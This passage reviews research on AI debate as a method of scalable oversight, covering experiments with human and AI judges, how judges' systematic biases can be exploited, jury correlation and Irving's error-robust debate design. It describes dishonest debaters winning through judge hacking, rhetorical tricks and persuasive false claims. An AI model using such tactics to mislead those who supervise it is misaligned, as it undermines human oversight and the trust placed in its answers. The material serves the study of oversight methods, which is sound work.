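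Next, each debater argued against a copy of itself, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge chose the right answer more often when the debater had a higher rating. Selection made both sides more persuasive, but it helped the honest side more. In consultancy, selection helped advisers defending wrong answers the most, and accuracy fell. Rewarding persuasiveness may therefore lead to better answers in a debate but worse ones from a single adviser.

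Almost all of this evidence comes from AI judges. People also judged two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, and were less accurate than they had been with GPT-4-Turbo, which fits the pattern. But their accuracy was about the same with both weaker debaters, even though the debaters' ratings were 139 points apart, so a rating from AI judges is only a rough guide to how a debater will do with human judges. Choosing among 16 arguments is also a mild form of optimisation, and a debater trained on many verdicts could learn tricks that none of the 16 would contain.

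### What the hidden story contributes

In Khan and colleagues' experiments with an AI judge, the judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Parrish and colleagues had earlier found something similar in people, who did best when given extracts without arguments. Khan and colleagues also surveyed human judges, and 81% of the 16 who responded said they relied mostly on the quotations.

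Without the certified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not find out. Khan and colleagues therefore expected useful forms of debate to need some equivalent, such as trusted data or the results of experiments.

They also tried debates without a hidden text. On nine of ten standard question sets, GPT-4 did worse when it judged a debate between copies of itself than when it answered directly. Debates between copies of GPT-4 also did not help Claude 2, a weaker model, answer general knowledge questions. These trials used only AI judges, but they show how much the 88% figure depends on the judge needing information that the debaters can supply and prove.

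### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Judges of the story debates had rarely begun with an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people do have opinions. They collected 121 true or false claims about it that experts had checked against scientific articles. They screened the claims for six of the nine properties that Irving and Askell had wanted in a test question.

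The researchers surveyed 650 people and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Each judge marked a claim as true or false, spent three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, and then answered again. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite both reliable and unreliable web pages, but the judges could not open them.

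| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Overall, judges' final accuracy was about ten percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. The difference was 15.2 points for the mainstream judges and 4.7 for the sceptics, though the sceptics' difference was not statistically significant. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The difference was larger for the mainstream judges because consultancy made them considerably less accurate.

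Consultants were very persuasive whether they were right or wrong. They changed the judge's mind 75% of the time when they argued for the truth and the judge had started out wrong, and 51% of the time when they argued for a falsehood and the judge had started out right. Judges were much less likely to give up a right answer in a debate. Among mainstream judges, this happened in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

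Debate was less effective at correcting confident mistakes. Judges who were wrong and at least 70% confident changed their minds after 33% of debates and 42% of consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance.

The order of the sessions and the selection of judges weaken the comparison between consultancy and debate. All the judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Judges' initial accuracy was similar in both formats, so the selected judges did not know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at using what they read.

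The study also provides less evidence about stubborn beliefs than its subject suggests. Sceptics began only about two to four points below the mainstream judges because many of the claims had little to do with the dispute between them. For example, a person who thinks all masks are useless can still correctly judge the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. The results show that people with contested views can learn from a debate about a specific fact, but not that a debate would change those views.

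Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges. Those judges' accuracy fell sharply when the consultant was wrong, and was steadier with debate. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges told to imitate the human participants were 78.5% accurate after debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves.

### Ten unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues wanted questions on which people would have weak beliefs. They chose ten developments in science and technology, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and pictures of black holes. For each, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, one true and one false.

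In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false statement was that the government had paid for exploratory research and lost interest when such flights proved unviable. Before seeing either statement, each judge said whether people had ever built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers used the answers to divide the judges into those with a correct general belief and those with a mistaken one, and kept the two groups roughly equal.

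The judge then chose between the specific statements and gave a confidence rating. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn, and the judge chose again. The researchers analysed 507 judgements. Each participant did only one session, so practice could not affect the comparison as it might have in the COVID-19 study.

| Format | Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
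|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |

The 16-point rise after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group happened to start ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more mistakes to correct. A fairer comparison separates the people who started with the right answer from those who started with the wrong one.

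Of the 54 people who were wrong before a debate, 19 (35%) corrected themselves, compared with 16 of 39 (41%) in consultancy. The difference was much larger among people who started with the right answer. After a debate, 4 of 38 (11%) gave it up, compared with 18 of 41 (44%) after a consultancy. As in the COVID-19 study, the opponent helped mainly by keeping people from being talked out of correct answers.

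Judges' confidence also rose most under consultancy, from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. This is a serious fault in a method of supervision, because a supervisor who feels better informed has less reason to look further.

Judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Carro and colleagues pooled the people who had read a debate and answered the same question again, including those who went on to discuss it in groups. Their accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% among those at least 75% confident. Raising the threshold to 85% increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left just over a quarter of the judgements. A developer could use confidence to decide which verdicts to check again, but judges above the higher threshold were still wrong about a quarter of the time.

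### Whether the correction carries over

Some judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement in the same field. After a debate about the ban on supersonic flights, for example, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If the debate had convinced the judge that supersonic passenger aircraft existed, the new question should be easier.

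These judges were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as those who answered the original question. Carro and colleagues took this as a sign that the benefit carries over. The evidence for this is thin, because the judges' accuracy was not significantly above guessing and the difference between the two groups could plausibly have been as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other.

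The rules also made transfer easier than usual, because each debater had to argue in line with the general belief behind its statement. A debater free to choose its own lies would probably tell smaller ones. Under these rules, the dishonest debater had to deny that reliable supersonic passenger aircraft existed, even though it could have defended its statement about American policy without doing so. Its opponent could reply with Concorde, and that example also helped with the next question.

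### Panels of judges

The last of Irving and Askell's seven questions was whether groups judge better than individuals. Carro and colleagues compared voting with discussion. They formed the voting panels after the experiment, without bringing anyone together, by sorting people who had separately read the same debate into 72 groups of three.

With a simple majority vote, the panels' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by the judges' confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weighted voting gave the best result of any method in the study, but it beat the simple majority by only two panels out of 72.

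Condorcet's jury theorem accounts for most of a panel's benefit over a single judge. If three independent judges are each right 57.6% of the time, the majority will be right about 61% of the time. The study tested only panels of three people, so it can't show how much a larger panel would add.

Discussing the debate afterwards did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. In one part of the study, two to four people read a debate, gave their verdicts and then talked for three to ten minutes in an online chat with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 52.0% before the debate, 63.0% after it and 62.2% after the discussion. Other participants discussed the debate with two AI models, each assigned to defend one of the statements. Their accuracy was 50.5% before the debate, 54.3% after it and 57.1% after the discussion, and neither increase was statistically significant.

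People became about five points more confident during both kinds of discussion. Separate votes therefore look like the better choice for a developer, because they are cheaper to collect and don't encourage people to become surer of the same answers.

### AI judges on the same questions

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to AI models weaker than Claude Opus 4.5. Some models gave their own answers. The researchers told the others to hold a general belief, correct for half of them and mistaken for the other half, to imitate the mixture of people in the human experiment. The table shows their accuracy before and after the debates.

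| AI judge | Own answers | With assigned beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Among the models giving their own answers, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing. When assigned beliefs, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed on average because it became slightly more accurate when its assigned belief was correct and slightly less accurate when that belief was wrong.

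According to the study's title, people correct their judgements through debate but weaker AI models do not. That is true of most of the models, but people and models started from very different positions, since most of the models already knew the facts and had little to learn. Even after its accuracy fell by six points, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the people were. When a model was instructed to believe something false, the experiment partly measured how firmly it followed instructions. Carro and colleagues acknowledged that their prompt may have seemed contradictory, since it instructed the model both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the arguments were good enough.

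They suggested that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. This fits the large gains when the story was hidden from judges, and the findings of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a study that used only AI judges.

Panels of AI judges were not reliably more accurate than single judges. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right. But in panels of seven that combined different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Because the models and personas varied together, it is unclear which of the two mattered.

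### How much 57.6% is worth

Participants in the study of unfamiliar technologies were right after 53 of 92 debates. This is weak evidence that debate made them reliable, because someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 9% of the time. There is good evidence that debate moved people towards the truth, since 19 of the 23 who changed their answers changed them in the right direction.

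A weak judge might still be useful for training, because a developer can average over many debates. Suppose a debater scores 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the judge is right 57.6% of the time, an honest debater scores about 0.15 per debate on average and a dishonest one about −0.15. With enough debates, this difference could teach honesty.

This works only if the judge's mistakes are not systematic. Judges who began with a mistaken general belief were right after 44.4% of debates, a large improvement on 20.0%. But an honest debater facing them would still lose more often than it won, and more debates with the same judges would teach it to lie more consistently. This problem is not visible in the average over all judges. On a subject where most people share a mistaken belief, most of the judges would hold it too.

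The debaters may also have made the judges' task easier than it would be in training. The researchers in all three studies told each model which side to take, and a model arguing for a falsehood usually had to argue against its own beliefs. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found the effect in its title on questions of opinion. Khan and colleagues noticed that their models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and chose questions about stories partly because this happened less with them. Some of the honest side's success may therefore come from the models' earlier training in honesty, and training them to win debates could weaken that honesty. If a model believed something false, it would be more persuasive on the wrong side.

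The questions also required little reasoning. A judge who has never heard of exascale computing can follow a debate about it after a sentence of explanation. Checking a long proof or a plan for a safe AI system means following many steps that depend on one another, and in arguments of that kind OpenAI's human debaters had found false claims they could not refute. Carro and colleagues listed the low demand for reasoning as a limitation of their study, and also noted as a limitation that they had written the statements themselves without having a specialist check them.

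None of these debaters had been trained on feedback from its judges. Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive of 16 arguments, and the other two groups used models as released and instructed them to argue.

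## How judges' biases can be exploited and what might correct them

A debater trained on human verdicts will learn which mistakes its judges keep making. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting those mistakes instead of by being right. The danger depends more on whether the mistakes follow a pattern than on how many there are.

Suppose two judges are each right in 70% of debates, so they get the same score on an accuracy test. One is careless and makes mistakes at random. The other is biased, always right about seven subjects out of ten and always wrong about the other three. An honest debater would win most debates on every subject with the careless judge, but would lose every debate on three subjects with the biased one.

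Random errors in judging slow training, while systematic errors change what the debaters learn. The Alignment Project lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error. A judge's weakness for a certain style of argument is especially useful to a dishonest debater, who can exploit it on any subject.

### Why more judges may not help

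If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If the three always make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a study of AI judges, uses a formula for the cases in between. It lets the judges' chance of being right vary from question to question, by an amount that depends on the correlation between their errors. For three judges who are each right 70% of the time, the formula gives these results:

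| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% |
| 0.2 | 74.5% |
| 0.5 | 71.4% |
| 0.7 | 70.4% |
| 1 | 70.0% |

Even a moderate correlation removes most of the benefit, and the correlations in the study were high. On LLMBar, a test in which the judge picks the response that better follows an instruction, juries built from a single Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, and those built from a MiniMax model had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71. Predictions that assumed independence were typically wrong by eight or nine percentage points. Allowing for the correlation cut the typical error to less than one point.

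Juries of different models have the same problem if the same questions are hard for all the models. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-member juries drawn from its five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

These figures come from AI models, and people may be less alike. An average correlation also doesn't show which questions people get wrong together. Suppose three people are each right 90% of the time on three-quarters of all questions, but share a prejudice that leaves them right only 10% of the time on the rest. Apart from that, their errors are independent. Each person is right 70% of the time overall, and the majority is right 73.6% of the time, so the jury looks like an improvement. But on the questions affected by the prejudice, the majority is right only 2.8% of the time, compared with 10%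 for each person, so a dishonest debater who raises those questions will win almost every time.

### Rhetorical tricks in detective debates

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether style alone can sway human judges. Each of their 369 participants read one AI-written debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. They earned $4.50, plus 50 cents if they were right.

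The researchers used four short mysteries with known solutions. They chose as the innocent suspect the one whom earlier readers of the puzzle had found most suspicious. Both debaters had the whole story, but the judges had not read it. Each debater described the case, accused a suspect and then rebutted the other side. Their instructions allowed them to interpret the story's facts but not to invent any.

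Each of the four stories had one plain debate. The researchers also applied each of four manipulations to either the side accusing the culprit or the side accusing the innocent suspect, and made two versions of each combination. This produced 64 manipulated debates, for a total of 68.

| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift towards the manipulated side, in percentage points | 95% interval |
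|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Moved information the judge had already read to a different place in the argument | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma or a straw man | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language that added no substance | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Argued at greater length, with one extra supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
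| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined shift was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but none of the four manipulations was significant by itself, and there was no sign that one worked better than another. These results are good evidence that presentation affected these judges, but weak evidence about any particular manipulation. The verbosity result is especially hard to interpret, because judges may have been responding to the content of an extra reason rather than to the added length.

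The 8.6 points measure the distance from a neutral midpoint, so moving a trick from one debater to the other would change each side's share of verdicts by about 17 points. In the researchers' statistical model, a trick's effect also depends on how strong the case was to begin with. If a liar used a trick of average strength, judges who would otherwise be right 90% of the time would be right about 86% of the time. Judges who would otherwise be right 55% of the time would be right about 46% of the time, so the liar would win more often than not.

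The combined result does not show that the tricks help liars more than honest debaters. If both sides learned the same trick, its effects might largely cancel out. The verdicts would still be less informative about who was right, and training would reward both debaters for working on their style.

### What the opponent could not say

The study's most important limit is that the opponent could not answer the manipulation. To make each manipulated debate, the researchers rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal but left the other side's words unchanged, so the opponent was replying to a plainer argument that the judge never saw. An honest debater could not point out a false dilemma or translate jargon. Debate is supposed to work because someone will object to such tactics, but the study shows only how far style can move a judge when nobody does.

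Screening also affected the size of the shift. Six AI models judged every debate first, and the researchers kept a manipulated version only if it moved at least one of them towards the manipulated side and none away from it. Otherwise they generated a new one. The 8.6-point shift therefore overestimates the effect of unscreened jargon or fallacies. It may underestimate the effect of a trained debater, which would also keep whatever works but would select tactics by their effect on human verdicts. Liu and colleagues told their models which tricks to use and did not test whether training would lead a model to discover them.

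Four mystery stories are also a very small sample. The interval around the 8.6 points accounts for variation between the people who might have been recruited, but not between the stories that might have been chosen.

The same problem affects one of the study's secondary results. Judges picked the culprit 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this difference as an effect of speaking order. They may be right, but the order never changed within a story, so the two figures come from different pairs of mysteries, and the pair in which the honest side spoke first may have been easier.

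Because the researchers assigned equal numbers of people to each story, the two figures average to an overall accuracy of about 52%, barely better than guessing. These judges had no certified quotations to rely on, unlike those in Khan and colleagues' experiment, who were right in 88% of debates. The arguments did little to help judges find the truth, so style could easily affect the verdict.

### Persuasion without a rebuttal

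In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, one speaker tried to change a listener's mind and nobody argued back. The AI models that outdid elite debaters also outdid professional fundraisers. In one experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence.

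The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much it changed opinions. More worryingly for debate, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and listeners' sense that a speaker had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (correlation 0.05).

In a debate, unlike in these conversations, an opponent has a reason to find the false claims and, under the original rules, needs to refute only one of them. The opponent is also a copy of the same model, so both sides share any advantage over human speakers. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how far listeners moved towards a policy position or a donation. These had no known right answer, so a large effect does not mean that listeners made more mistakes.

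In the studies of COVID-19 claims and unfamiliar technologies, judges gave up right answers much less often after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, which is direct evidence that an opponent helps. But a rebuttal works only if the judge can tell that it is sound, and a judge who can't recognise a false claim may not recognise a sound rebuttal of it either.

The AI models' persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 when the researchers asked people about the policies again a median of ten months later. This may limit chatbots' influence on politics, but it does not protect debate, because the judge's verdict becomes a training signal straight away.

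### Choosing and training better judges

The remedy closest to the 2019 proposal is to find or train "superjudges" who don't fall for tricks. Some of Liu and colleagues' participants may have had this ability. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, to avoid putting judges on their guard. Someone who had just rejected a debater's case may have been more willing to call that debater biased, so noticing the trick may not have caused the better verdict.

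Only 33 of the 369 people correctly identified the type of manipulation they had seen. Those 33 chose the manipulated side less often than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Training judges to recognise common tricks is an obvious next experiment, but a debater could respond by learning a trick the training left out.

Telling judges what to look for may be more useful. Among the participants who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time and the others 46%. This too is only a correlation, and physical evidence may have been more revealing in some of the stories than in others. Liu and colleagues suggest a checklist that makes judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. They cite research on courts, where checklists have made different judges' decisions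 more alike.

Judges can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. If they all follow the same checklist, they may all miss whatever it omits, and their errors will become more correlated. A checklist could therefore improve each judge's decisions but reduce the benefit of using a jury.

Developers also need to decide whom to select as judges. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were less confident before a debate gained about four percentage points more from it than confident ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that willingness to learn may matter as much as knowledge. Professional experience is probably not enough, since courtroom judges are also prone to anchoring.

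### Juries with different blind spots

In a recursive debate, as in OpenAI's later physics debates, the debaters keep narrowing the dispute until they reach a claim simple enough to judge. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) shows that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and argues on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. Konstantinos Voudouris, the cognitive scientist on the UK institute's alignment team, wrote the paper with Witte and Akata.

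Recursion makes systematic errors dangerous even when they are rare. Suppose that an honest debater's case rests on 1,000 small claims, all true, and that the judge would wrongly reject 1% of such claims. A dishonest opponent who knows the judge's blind spots can win by disputing any one of the roughly ten claims that fall in them. If each claim has the same 1% chance of falling in a blind spot, the honest case will almost certainly contain at least one such claim.

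If three judges vote and their blind spots are independent, two of them would wrongly reject the same claim only about 0.03% of the time. The chance that the honest case contains at least one such claim then falls to about 26%, but it stays close to 100% if all three judges have the same blind spots. Asking people who are wrong about different things can therefore remove a systematic error that would persist if one person were asked repeatedly.

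For this reason, Voudouris, Witte and Akata stressed the judge's worst-case accuracy across all the claims that a debater could steer towards, rather than the average. They also predicted that majority voting would preserve an error that most jurors share, however large the jury. They left open how well jurors' confidence matches their accuracy, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should talk to each other, and whether a jury should include both people and AI models.

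In Carro and colleagues' experiments, votes by panels of three people were more accurate than those of single judges, but discussion did not clearly improve accuracy further. AI panels showed why discussion can be harmful. When the panel was seven copies of one model, jurors in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In seven-member panels with varied models and personas, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. However, none of the debaters was looking for blind spots the jurors shared, so the experiments tested average accuracy, not the worst case.

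A developer could easily assemble a large jury of AI models, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that shared weights, data and training methods may make AI systems' work more correlated than people's. Recruiting people from different professions and countries might make the jurors' judgments more independent, but it would not help with errors that nearly everyone makes.

### Limits on the debaters' style

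Developers can also stop debaters from using some tricks. After training models through debate, Kenton and colleagues concluded that debaters will exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them.

Limiting length is the correction with the best evidence. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI model to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 percentage points. But listeners found its arguments weaker and said they had learned less, with both ratings falling by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. A length limit therefore removes useful information as well as reducing persuasion. Short statements also made it harder for OpenAI's human debaters to explain an ambiguity.

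A separate model could rewrite both debaters' arguments in plain language before the judge reads them, which should remove most jargon and equalise the tone. It could not safely remove a false dilemma, because the flaw is in the reasoning, not the wording, and the model would have to decide which side was reasoning badly. The opposing debater is better placed to point out the flaw.

Rewriting arguments in a uniform style could also hide from the judge signs of whether a debater is trustworthy. People can sometimes tell whether an expert is trustworthy from the expert's tone, confidence or crispness, and The Alignment Project asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. If they do, they would probably not last long in training anyway, because training would push a debater that loses for sounding evasive to sound frank.

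A follow-up to the detective study could show how much developers need to restrict debaters by comparing debates in which the opponent can answer the manipulated argument with debates in which it can't. If the reply removed most of the 8.6-point shift, debate itself would correct most of the bias, and developers could leave debaters fairly unrestricted.

### Designing a debate around the judge's mistakes

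UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" among the conditions debate needs to work. Irving (2025), also writing for UK AISI, tried to relax that condition in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He asked how a debate could still reach the right answer if people are wrong about some questions and nobody knows which ones.

Theorists treat a debate as a shortcut through a calculation too long for anyone to carry out in full. The calculation is a huge tree of questions, and a person answers the simple ones at the ends of the branches. Irving represents the person as a function:

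H : X → ΔY

The function H models the human judge. For each question in the set X, it gives a probability for every answer in Y, because people do not always answer the same question in the same way. If H makes only random errors, repeating the question and taking the most common answer can correct for them. If H is systematically wrong, the calculation has to use different questions to reach its conclusion.

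Irving assumes that H is wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions. He then lets the debaters work out whether an argument could survive that many errors. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may choose a set of up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace H's answers to them with any answers he likes.

Bob will change the answers that hurt Alice most. If her argument survives his changes, it should also survive the person's real errors, as long as they don't outnumber the changes Bob is allowed. Irving states that, with debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her statement is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

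Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may change ten answers. If Alice's case is a single chain of reasoning, he can break it by changing one answer. If she has eleven arguments, each sufficient by itself and each based on different questions, he can break at most ten and she wins. The drawback is that Alice will lose when she defends a true statement with only one line of support.

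Bob could never write out his choice for every possible question, so Irving adapted cross-examination, the rule that uses a saved copy of a debater:

1. The debaters receive the question, and the system saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff.
2. Whenever the debate reaches a question for the person, Cliff decides whether Bob may replace the answer. The system resets Cliff each time, so he can't adapt his decisions to the course of the debate.
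3. The system tests Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that he does not reject more than the permitted fraction.
4. Alice and Bob debate, and both can predict what Cliff will do.

Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving did not know how to avoid this. He was also unsure how much of the result would hold for debaters with limited computing power.

The more basic difficulty is deciding which set of questions ε is a fraction of. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate into that 1%. Developers could instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters raise, since those can be observed. They would then have to assume that people are reliable on an unusual set of questions that the debaters helped choose.

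Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, raised two objections in a comment on Irving's proposal. One was that Bob's allowance may be far too large. His example replaces the person with an oracle that can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop. The answers relevant to one particular program are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers, so Bob could replace every one of them. Alice would then have no case unless she could settle the matter without the oracle. The same could happen in a specialised field of science, where all the relevant questions make up much less than 1% of what people know about.

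His other objection was that experiments can't measure ε on questions whose answers nobody knows. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Where they couldn't, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. He conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It sets ε by how much caution the system can exercise and still do useful work, and if people's real error rate is higher than ε, Alice can win with an argument that depends on their mistakes.

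## Tests that replace the human judge with a weaker AI model

In many recent debate experiments, a strong AI model argues and a weaker one judges, standing in for a person supervising a system more capable than they are. These tests have covered mathematics, programming and logic, which the large human experiments left out, and have produced results less favourable to debate. Judges usually do better with debate than with ordinary consultancy, but often no better than they do alone.

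### Why researchers use AI judges

Researchers replace human judges with weaker AI models mainly to save money and time. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues used AI judges to cut costs and test changes faster, and requested about five million pieces of text from their models. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI models. Unlike a person, a model can also judge the same question under every set of rules without remembering its earlier answers.

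Sometimes the AI judge in a test is the same one that will be used in practice. A developer who trains a model with RLAIF will use an AI rater, so a test with that rater measures what the developer needs to know. The results are harder to interpret when researchers want to draw conclusions about people.

To stand in for a human judge, a model doesn't have to be exactly as accurate as a person. But if one set of rules works better than another for AI judges, it should also work better for people, and the same arguments should mislead both. General agreement between models and people is not enough. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found 36 AI judges whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings, but warned that this did not guarantee human-like judgement. A model that scored every answer one point higher than people did would correlate perfectly with them, yet it would pass answers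 that people would fail.

*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) tested something closer to a debate judge's task, deciding when to rely on an AI system. The researchers asked models to play the users in an earlier experiment with people and compared how much reliance varied between subject areas such as mathematics and law. A new sample of the same number of people would have missed the published differences by about 2.5 percentage points. None of the sampled models did better than assuming that the subject area made no difference, which would have missed them by 4.6 points.

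AI judges also have a bias that people don't share. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that they favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. An AI judge may therefore accept a debater's false claim because it makes the same mistake. Prior beliefs are another problem, especially on questions of opinion. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, which used such questions, lists its use of an AI judge as a limitation.

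### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the good results with hidden stories extended to other kinds of question. They took 128 questions from each of nine collections and gave every question two possible answers. In three collections, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. Five others covered subjects such as school mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and one combined text with images. In these six, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

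Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones, all far less capable than the best models of 2026. Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every kind of task. The comparison with a judge answering alone, without the article, was much less favourable:

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
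| Gemma 7B | No better than answering alone | Worse than answering alone |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Worse than answering alone |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it had no stronger model to learn from. One barely significant gain across these judges is weak evidence that debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. On the questions with images, judges' results with debate were not significantly different from their results when answering alone.

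Every judge did better by reading the article than by judging a debate, even where debate helped most. Debate gave judges some of the information they were missing, but a developer who can show the judge the source should do so.

Changes that ought to help had little effect. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, and letting debaters choose the best of four drafts did not noticeably improve accuracy. Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding made no difference or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspected that weak judges were replacing the debaters' reasoning with their own, which was worse. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, but by less than in the earlier experiments with hidden stories.

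### What happens when the adviser chooses a side

Kenton and colleagues also compared open debate with open consultancy, the harder baseline. In open debate, one debater defends the answer it would have chosen, and the other has to oppose that answer.

Under open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept the adviser's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. Open debate made them slightly less accurate when the first debater was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. Overall, judges were about equally accurate under both methods when nothing was hidden from them, and more accurate under open consultancy when the article was hidden.

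For training, the difference between right and wrong answers may matter more than overall accuracy. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes measuring how much more reward a model gets for arguing for the truth:

score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after a model argues for it, and p_false is the corresponding probability for the false answer. Suppose a trusting judge assigns 90% to whatever answer the adviser defends. The score difference is then zero, so training does not favor true answers over false ones. If adding an opponent lowers the probabilities to 80% for true answers and 40% for false ones, the difference becomes about 0.69 in natural logarithms. If most of the adviser's answers are right, the trusting judge could still be more accurate.

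### When a critic helps a judge who can see everything

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for a condition that would predict when debate helps a judge if no information is hidden from it. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from coloured grids and applying it to a new one. A model called the proposer wrote a solution. Another copy of the same model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and both then argued for two rounds. A weaker model, the judge, labelled the solution correct or incorrect. For comparison, the proposer also argued without a critic, a setup called open consultancy.

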